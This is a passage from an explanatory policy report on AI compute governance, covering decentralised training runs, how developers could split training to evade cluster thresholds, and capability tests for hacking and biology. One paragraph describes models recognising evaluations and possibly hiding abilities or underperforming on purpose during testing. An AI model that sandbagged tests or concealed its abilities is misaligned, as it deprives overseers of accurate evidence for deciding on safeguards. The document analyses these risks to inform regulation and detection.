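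According to Prime Intellect, a company that organises distributed training, links inside a cluster can carry up to 800 Gbit/s, while links between distant sites carry 0.2 to 100 Gbit/s. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload at 0.06 Gbit/s would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged gradients at every step.

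### Letting each site train alone

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every site starts from the same model and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. Each then reports how far its parameters have moved, and the system averages the reports:

average change = sum over sites of (old parameters − site's new parameters) ÷ number of sites

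The system treats this average as one large gradient and uses it to update the shared model, which it then sends back to all the sites. Each update also keeps some of the direction of earlier ones. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this gives much better models than simply averaging the copies. In the original experiments, sites trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

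Later methods also reduce how much data the sites send. Streaming DiLoCo sends a fraction of the parameters at a time, at 4 bits each, while each site keeps training. SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and saves the rest for later rounds. With SparseLoCo, an exchange for the model with 100 billion parameters would take 22 seconds instead of 27 minutes.

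No one yet knows how much compression a large training run can tolerate in its late stages. In Reddy's simulations, a tiny network trained to completion needed about 5 bits per value, while 1 bit was enough for a small language model early in its training.

The number of sites is a more serious limit, because copies of a model that train separately grow different from each other, and averaging them then produces a worse model. Epoch AI reports that training at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single site to get the same result. No one has tested training across nearly that many sites.

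DiLoCo also requires each site to have enough memory for the whole model. In pipeline parallelism, each computer instead holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, so small machines can help train a big model, though they have to communicate constantly. This communication slows training less as models grow, since doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data passed along.

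Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining. Computers can use a slightly outdated copy of the model to generate attempts at a task, so they do not have to wait for every update. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way with over 800 contributing nodes (computers or groups of computers in the network). The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

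### How large the runs have been

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (2024) was one of the first large models trained over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest known model trained this way, by training compute, as of late 2026. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) and *Agora* (Pluralis Research, 2026) report two more recent runs. The parameter formula gives the training compute for those two.

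| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s in total |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 20 nodes, each with eight B200s |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100s in five US data centres |
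| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards |

Cruz calls Orion-100B the largest pretraining run over the open internet, but it is the largest only by number of parameters. The developers stopped it after about two days to save money, and it used about 1/700 of Covenant's compute. The run did show that single chips in different buildings can jointly train a model far too big for any one of them, at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place.

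Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned now. Covenant-72B used a little over half of Llama 2's compute, but this is weak evidence that distributed training is as efficient as training at one site, because its developers had better training data than Meta did in 2023. Factors other than compute can also affect scores greatly. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model by Nous Research, used about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, five times as many as INTELLECT-1, but scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give.

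Training runs spread over many sites still use far less compute than frontier runs. INTELLECT-1 used about a 600th of the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out a few months earlier. Covenant used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. The gap between Covenant and some current models may be smaller, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, or at most about 200 times Covenant's total.

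Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Growth in the largest decentralised run has since slowed to roughly fivefold a year, based on an eightfold rise between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant.

Epoch AI thought bandwidth would not stop these projects but doubted that they could assemble enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's hardware is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI site that could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 operations. But Bitcoin pays people to run its machines, and an AI project would need to offer something comparable.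 Epoch AI did not expect decentralised training to reach the frontier this decade.

### One company with several data centres

The companies with the most chips have reason to spread training over many sites because no single place can supply enough electricity. SemiAnalysis expected Google to connect four sites in Iowa and Nebraska into one gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed it would reach at a single site.

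Google has since done this with much slower links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In this version of the method, sites do not wait for each other. A central program merges updates once enough sites have reported, so a breakdown at one site does not stop the rest. In simulations with eight data centres, this version needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training. Models from the two methods scored almost the same in real tests, at 64.1% and 64.4%. Google also mixed two generations of its chips in one run.

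The company still knows its total compute, so a total-operations threshold applies as before. A cluster-size threshold would also cover each site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt network performing 2 × 10^22 operations per second. Each of the 23 sites in its example would perform almost 9 × 10^20 if the work were spread evenly, which is almost nine times the cluster threshold in the 2023 order.

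A regulator would still have to add the sites together to learn how large a training run they could support. The 2023 order counted each data centre separately, while the US export rule of November 2026 counts networked data centres together, which is better suited to training spread over many sites.

### Volunteers who pool their machines

Regulators can easily find open training networks, because they recruit in public, but cluster-size thresholds can miss them. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run without approval, and software filtered the contributions, partly by testing whether a sample of them reduced the model's loss. The run's roughly 160 chips had a combined TPP of about 6.4 million, just over half the 12 million at which the new export rule applies to a data centre.

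The total-operations threshold still works in principle, because someone can add up the contributions. It has not mattered so far, because Covenant used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If a network did cross the threshold, officials would need to decide who the developer was. For Covenant, the obvious candidate is Covenant AI, which organised the run. California's definition is hard to apply to such a network, because it covers a person who has used or intends to use enough computing power, and each volunteer uses only a little.

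The answer is even less clear when participants train separately. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* (2026) describes a 70-day competition in which each participant tried to train a better version of the current best model. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 contests, and each winning model became the new starting point. Under the counting rule that Erben and colleagues propose, the losers' operations would not count, although the organisers needed many attempts to find each improvement. The total would include the operations of every successive winner, and someone would have to collect those figures from people who may never have met.

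Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on large data centres, decentralised training projects limit which models regulation can reach. It expects these projects to lag behind the frontier, but not by very much.

### A developer that avoids registration

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who, unlike those in the cases so far, is trying to avoid being seen. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring countries to register every cluster faster than 16 H100s. Each Covenant node would have needed registration, since its eight B200s are about as fast as 20 H100s.

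Rahman considers a developer that has ample money and training text and keeps each site within the 16-chip limit. The sites communicate at 0.1 Gbit/s, an ordinary broadband speed. The authorities are looking for the operation, and the training run may last up to 740 days.

The time limit comes from an older argument by Epoch AI. If hardware, methods and budgets keep improving, a very long run will lose to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. The longest worthwhile run is

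years = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + methods growth + spending growth)

where each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At the current rates in Rahman's paper (1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold), the sum is about 2.67, which gives 4.5 months. Under strong international restraint, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%, which gives about two years. A treaty that slowed AI would thus also give a secret project more time to finish.

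The simulation discounts the operations for two kinds of waste. The copies of the model drift apart, and small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the developer trains too small a model on too much text. The target below accounts only for drift, and the last column accounts for both.

| Target (operations at a single site) | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-proportioned run |
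|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At 10^25 FLOP, training across many sites costs about three times as much as training at one site. At 10^26 FLOP, the developer pays $3.8 billion for a model that a well-designed run using about a fifth as much compute could match.

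The lower rows are also the least believable. The model in the last row has 180 billion parameters, and by the parameter formula it would train on about 230 trillion tokens, about 16 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Rahman concedes that the simulation makes generous assumptions about data, but puts the requirement at only tens of trillions of tokens. The efficiency figures come mostly from experiments with up to 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and Rahman extrapolates them to up to 250 times as many copies.

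The results also depend heavily on run time. Rahman writes that the set-ups would still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins in six months, which is true of the larger ones if the relevant threshold is 10^24. But the 34 sites would reach only about 2.5 × 10^24 in that time, a quarter of their target. The result at the bottom of the table therefore deserves little weight. The one at the top is hard to dismiss because it needs only two sites and a few times as much compute as Covenant used openly.

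### Finding a run that nobody declares

Rahman rejects two ways of policing the links. Limiting everyone's internet speed would burden the whole population, and monitoring traffic would probably catch very little. More promising measures look for the chips, the people or the money:

- **Chip registries.** Officials would record who owns AI chips and check where they are. Distributed training wastes compute, so it needs more chips and leaves a larger gap in the records. Chips already in use often lack the features for location checks.
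- **Whistleblower rewards.** Running hundreds of sites takes many employees, and any of them could report it. The US securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill to offer rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.
- **Financial investigation.** Buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips leaves a trail, at least in a market economy.
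- **Inspections at short notice.** The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022. One discovered training site could lead inspectors to others.

Rahman would also add memory to the metric, because it determines how large a model a site can hold and every cluster-size threshold so far measures only speed. Chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed, so Rahman would require registration for any site that exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. In the simulation, this cuts the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer then needs about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 costs roughly 50% more. The extra cost would not stop a rich developer, but investigators would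 have many more chances to find a site.

These measures work better against companies than against governments. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, whose employees a foreign programme can hardly reach. Registries and inspections get only a medium rating against states.

*The Closing Window* adds that governments could register even smaller clusters, which would require more intrusive monitoring, and could restrict research into distributed training. Restricting this research looks very difficult, since Google does it for everyday reasons such as electricity shortages and broken chips.

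### Does decentralised training defeat thresholds?

In his 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that training spread over many sites might undermine proposals to make data centres verify the identity of customers who buy enough computing to train a large model. A customer who wants to stay anonymous can divide the run among several data centres and buy less than that amount from each. Ball expected the technique to improve because nearly everyone in AI would gain from it, including large companies short of power, universities with few chips and Chinese developers under export controls.

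He acknowledged that in 2024 nobody knew whether a run could span data centres with different owners, how far apart they could be or whether they could use different chips. Later runs have largely settled these points in favour of his argument. Covenant combined machines from different owners, NVIDIA used two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, and Google mixed chip generations. It is still unknown whether thousands of small sites can train a frontier model.

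Ball's argument applies to customer checks and cluster-size thresholds, which a developer can avoid by dividing its purchases, much as buyers in the 1990s linked computers that each fell below the export limit. It does not apply in the same way to a total-operations threshold. A run of 10^26 operations has the same total when it is divided among a thousand buildings, so the developer owes the same legal duties. But the regulator loses evidence, because cloud companies' records are among the few independent checks on a developer's declared total, and they are less useful when each company sees a small share of the run.

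The risk that developers will scatter their hardware to evade a law depends on what the law demands. California's SB 53 requires safety plans and reports from large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer would have little reason to spend $3.8 billion on scattered hardware to avoid those requirements. A ban on training above 10^24 operations creates a much stronger motive, and at that level the hardware in the simulation costs less than $2 million. Ball warned that trying to control AI too tightly could drive its development out of sight, and this warning applies most strongly to a strict ban.

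Rahman proposes combining a registry with informants and inspections. This seems workable while a dangerous model takes hundreds of sites to train, but it gets harder as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years, slightly less than the Covenant network used with some 20 nodes.

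## Testing models directly for dangerous abilities

Every metric described so far rests on the assumption that a more capable model is also more dangerous. This assumption holds better for hacking than for biology. Training compute could predict general ability perfectly and still predict danger poorly if the harmful skills depend on something else, such as a particular kind of data.

### A lower limit for biology

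President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. This was a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of them. The government was also particularly worried about biological weapons, and CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* describes a section of the order devoted to biological risk.

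The lower limit covered only the largest biological models of its time. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one model well above it, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained on protein sequences with about 6 × 10^23 operations. More than a dozen models came within a factor of ten of the limit.

Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, went further. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, according to NVIDIA. The parameter formula gives

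6 × 40 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

or more than 20 times the 2023 limit. President Trump had revoked the order by then, and the general thresholds now in force are too high to cover Evo 2.

Evo 2 also shows why compute may mislead in biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that Evo 2's developers left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data. Leaving out such data makes a model worse at tasks involving viruses, so Evo 2, one of the largest models in the field, is probably less worrying than its compute suggests.

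The same survey covers 1,196 models. The training compute estimates Epoch AI could find ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and a single H100 performs 10^17 in about four minutes. Epoch AI judged that progress in biology depends more on data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. This judgement carries some weight because Epoch AI usually focuses its analysis on compute, but it did not measure the relationship.

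Nobody seems to have published a study comparing training compute with assessed risk across biological models. The closest work is an index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They assessed 57 leading tools and marked 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber (RAND, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*). The assessment considered what each tool could contribute to misuse and how mature and available it was (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that 61.5% of the high-risk tools, or 8 of the 13, are fully open source. A researcher could add training compute to these ratings, but compute estimates exist for only a small share of biological models.

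The developers of ESM, a family of protein models, found that what their models learned about protein structure and function improved predictably with compute, according to Latent Space's *ESM*. But *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) reports that in several classes of biological model, larger models do not consistently beat smaller ones. These findings can both be true, because compute may improve a model's general grasp of proteins while its skill at any one task depends on whether it was trained on the relevant data.

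A separate problem was that the lower limit applied only to models trained "mainly" on biological data. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses around ten trillion tokens of data. Epoch AI estimates that its developer could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and the data would still be mostly ordinary text, so the lower limit would not apply. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise warns that developers could easily manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data.

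Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, propose dropping compute from the trigger. A biological model would be reviewed before training if its developer could reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, or if its training data ranked above the lowest level of a five-level sensitivity scale. Like a compute threshold, this trigger applies before the model exists. It works in biology because scientists often know from the start what single purpose a model will serve, whereas developers of general-purpose models usually can't predict which dangerous skills will emerge.

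### Hacking and the frontier

Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so it should improve along with general ability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws in software from writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw.

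Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

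A hardware metric would probably track exploit writing better than flaw finding. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but a defender or attacker can run many searches with small models in parallel, so a threshold on training compute would miss much of this ability. Exploit writing seems to depend more on frontier models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fits the existing trend after accounting for its larger size. If he is right, compute did track the danger in this case, but outsiders cannot check because Anthropic has not published the model's training compute.

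Open-weight models gain such skills soon after the best closed models do. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking. That summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has since widened.

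Even if US chip limits caused the whole lag, they would give defenders about half a year, which is long enough to fix many programs if people install the fixes. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, and limits on training don't affect that cost.

### One score from many benchmarks

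If neither data nor skill follows compute closely, the obvious alternative is to measure ability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for general ability, using the S-shaped formula described earlier, in which a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Models do not all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap.

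The formula determines only the differences between models' scores, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 154, with a range of 152 to 158. In May 2026, Epoch AI described an 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-5.5 at about 158. The best open-weight models also trailed the best closed ones by about 8 points, or four months.

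The table sets Epoch AI's scores beside what is known of training compute.

| Model | Training compute | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 111 | 95–120 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 7 × 10^23 | 117 | 102–120 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128 | 115–131 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | more than GPT-5 | 137 | 131–139 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | less than GPT-4.5 | 150 | fixed |

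Compute predicts the index fairly well among models that one developer trains in the same way. Meta trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B on the same amount of text, so the larger model took ten times the compute. It scores 19 points higher. The relationship is loose across developers and years. GPT-5 scores 13 points higher than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute. OpenAI's o1 reasons for much longer than GPT-4o and scores 14 points higher, though it probably had little extra training.

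The uncertainty range is 25 points wide for Falcon and 7 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the index is much more reliable for comparing recent models than for tracing progress back to 2022.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability as a length of time. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes them. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve:

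chance of success = S(slope × (log of time horizon − log of task length))

The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model may finish much sooner.

Time horizons have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026). They now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

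A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a 27-hour task, so one can't rely on it for a three-day job. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which requires tasks a quarter as long, or just under seven hours. A company that needs reliable work would look at this shorter figure, but the 50% figure may be the relevant one for an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

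Reasoning models seem to explain why progress on both measures sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that these models made a one-off jump on the ECI, on METR's horizons and on a mathematics index, and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that did show it focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on them is therefore better evidence of hacking ability than of ability in biology.

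### Tests for particular dangers

Using general scores to track danger still requires an assumption about how ability translates into danger. Tests for particular dangers are meant to avoid that assumption, and the cheapest kind is a set of expert questions. In biology, most of these sets quickly became too easy to measure further progress. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but later reached near-perfect scores on most public question sets, with one exception being VCT, a virology test. Such questions also measure knowledge rather than the practical skill that much laboratory work requires.

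Hacking is easier to test in full because testers can build the target. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a chain of steps without help. On CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of this kind by the security company Irregular, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

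Uplift trials measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. Testers give the same task to a group with the model and a group without it, then compare the results. In a trial of planning for a biological attack, Claude Opus 4 gave a 2.53-fold uplift, according to *AI and Biological Risk*. Anthropic considered this low enough for the risk to be acceptable, but too high to rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3.

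Most trials of this kind assess only written plans. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports few public attempts to measure AI's effect on people doing actual laboratory work. Even a perfect trial would not give the probability of an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models that probability using six parameters, the first of which is the number of people with both the intent and the resources. AI affects only some of these parameters.

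Tests for dangerous abilities are still proxies for harm, but much closer ones than a count of operations. A 2024 paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise calls capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute a very imperfect one.

### Tests wear out

A major advantage of test results over compute thresholds is that they keep their meaning as methods improve. If a model can break into a certain network today, that ability will mean the same thing next year, even if the next model needs much less compute to do it. Over time, though, the test becomes worse at distinguishing between strong models.

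FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is an extreme example of how briefly a test can last. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The test lasted fourteen months, compared with more than a decade for MTOPS as the United States' unit for computer exports.

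Because the formula is S-shaped, a nearly saturated benchmark reveals little about differences in ability. With a slope of 1, two extra units of ability raise a score from 50% to 88%. Near the top, the same two units raise it only from 95% to 99%, a gap that a few faulty questions could easily hide. Something like this happened with Mythos Preview. Many observers thought GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking, partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the tests available in the spring. Newer, harder tests revealed a large gap between them.

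A saturated test can still show that a model is above a capability threshold, but not how far above. A regulator would want to know the margin when deciding whether to require extra paperwork or halt the release.

Some tests also have a maximum achievable score below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can take control of a program through each of 898 known flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a full score, so a model that succeeds on half the flaws gets 77%.

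AISI has been replacing its hacking tests with harder ones since 2023. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the new trend, and a newer version of Mythos completed every attack simulation AISI had.

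### What a low score means

A high score proves that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. The number of attempts alone can change the result enormously. If a model succeeds on one try in ten, its score is 10% when testers count single attempts. OpenAI's cyber ranges count a success if any of 16 attempts works, and by that rule the same model would score

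1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81%

Results also depend on how many tokens the model may use, which tools it has, and whether testers prompt it to continue when it stops too soon. A regulator would have to specify all of this before it could compare two companies' scores.

Timing is another problem, because a test needs a trained model. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but the results may understate the final model's abilities. For example, several early comparisons used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that partner organisations received was far better.

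A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Test tasks tend to look artificial, and a model trained on a lot of text about AI evaluation may notice. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Testers mostly learn that a model has recognised a test when it mentions this in its written reasoning. A drop in such remarks could mean that the model notices tests less often, or only that it writes about them less.

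A model that hides its abilities during testing has no influence over how many operations the chips performed, although a company can misreport that number. If a regulator suspects that a model is hiding its abilities, a large compute total combined with poor test results would be a reason to test it again.

### Harder tests, outside testers and a trigger

Evaluators usually respond to saturation by writing harder tasks. This has worked for hacking benchmarks, where the newer ones separated models that the old ones could not. But the tasks are getting expensive. To time a 27-hour task, METR has to pay a skilled person for more than three working days, and it needs many such tasks and several people for each. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a task at the limit of the best models will take a person about seven weeks of full-time work by late 2027.

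Results from real work can replace some artificial tests. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, likened Mythos Preview to elite security researchers after using it on its own code, while the maintainers of curl were unimpressed. Neither result depends on an artificial task that the model might recognise. But such reports are hard to turn into a legal threshold because organisations have different code and budgets.

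Outside testing reduces the conflict of interest that arises when a company tests its own product. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI found a marked improvement in multi-step attacks, which supported Anthropic's account. Irregular told Epoch AI that its results for different companies' models were comparable, which is useful because each company publishes its results separately. Outsiders can test closed models only with the access the developer grants. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but usually only after its release, when it can no longer be recalled. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks and refused none of the dangerous ones.

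Thorough testing costs too much to apply to every model, so someone still has to decide which models to test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* would use training compute to make that choice, as the EU's law already does.

A training-compute threshold no longer triggers testing for every model worth testing, because better methods and distillation let some of them fall below it. A regulator could add a second trigger based on a general score that is easy to measure, for example by testing any model within 8 ECI points of the top-scoring model. In May 2026, that rule would have covered the best open-weight models, regardless of their training compute.

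A rule based on general benchmarks would miss specialised biological models, which are not tested on them. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's survey came with any test of risky abilities, and most of those were large language models. Universities build most of the specialised models and seldom have money or staff for safety testing. The review that Hanke and colleagues propose seems more practical for them, because scientists can answer its first two questions in a grant application: what the model is for, and what data it will learn from.

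## Pretraining loss as a shared limit

Tests of ability reflect improvements in methods, but they cost a lot and soon become too easy. Pretraining loss also falls when methods improve, and a developer can measure it automatically on any text that its model has not seen. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit based on pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that such a limit would not account for much of what makes current models capable.

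### How loss works

A language model goes through a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester takes the probability p that it gave to the token that really came next and works out −ln p, the negative natural logarithm. This is 0 if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the right token a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Loss is the average over all N tokens in the text:

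loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

If a model gives the right tokens of a four-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, its loss is

(0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.66

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, about 1.9 in this case, so the loss is the natural log of the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

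Loss also measures compression, because a program can give short codes to tokens to which a model assigns high probability and longer codes to the rest. Dividing the total loss by ln 2 gives the number of bits needed. A thousand tokens take about 1,430 bits at a loss of 0.99 per token and about 1,000 bits at 0.69. Pachocki therefore treats pretraining as building ever better compressors.

More compute lowers the loss because the developer can train a larger model on more text, and the model picks up rarer patterns. Better designs and better data lower it too, by getting more out of each operation. A scaling law with both effects looks like this:

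loss = floor + a × (efficiency × training compute)^(−b)

Pretraining loss depends only on the product of efficiency and compute, so doubling either has the same effect. A developer with more efficient methods can match a rival's loss with less compute. Its model may then fall below a compute threshold that the rival's model exceeds, but a limit on loss applies to both models equally. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), prefers loss to compute for this reason.

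Loss also provides some of the early warning that makes compute attractive as a metric. A developer can forecast loss from smaller runs, monitor it during training and stop before the model reaches a limit. Unlike testing for dangerous abilities, measuring loss doesn't require eliciting the model's best performance.

A lower loss does not always mean a more accurate model, though. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that extra confidence has to come with enough extra accuracy, or the loss gets worse. Take two models that each predict ten tokens:

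- One ranks the right token first eight times, with a probability of 0.7, and gives it 0.2 the other two times. Its loss is 0.61.
- The other ranks the right token first nine times, with a probability of 0.95, but gives it only 0.0001 the tenth time. Its loss is 0.97.

The more accurate model has the higher loss because of one confident mistake. Over millions of tokens such cases tend to average out, but small differences in loss are still weak evidence of a difference in ability.

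### OpenAI's proposal

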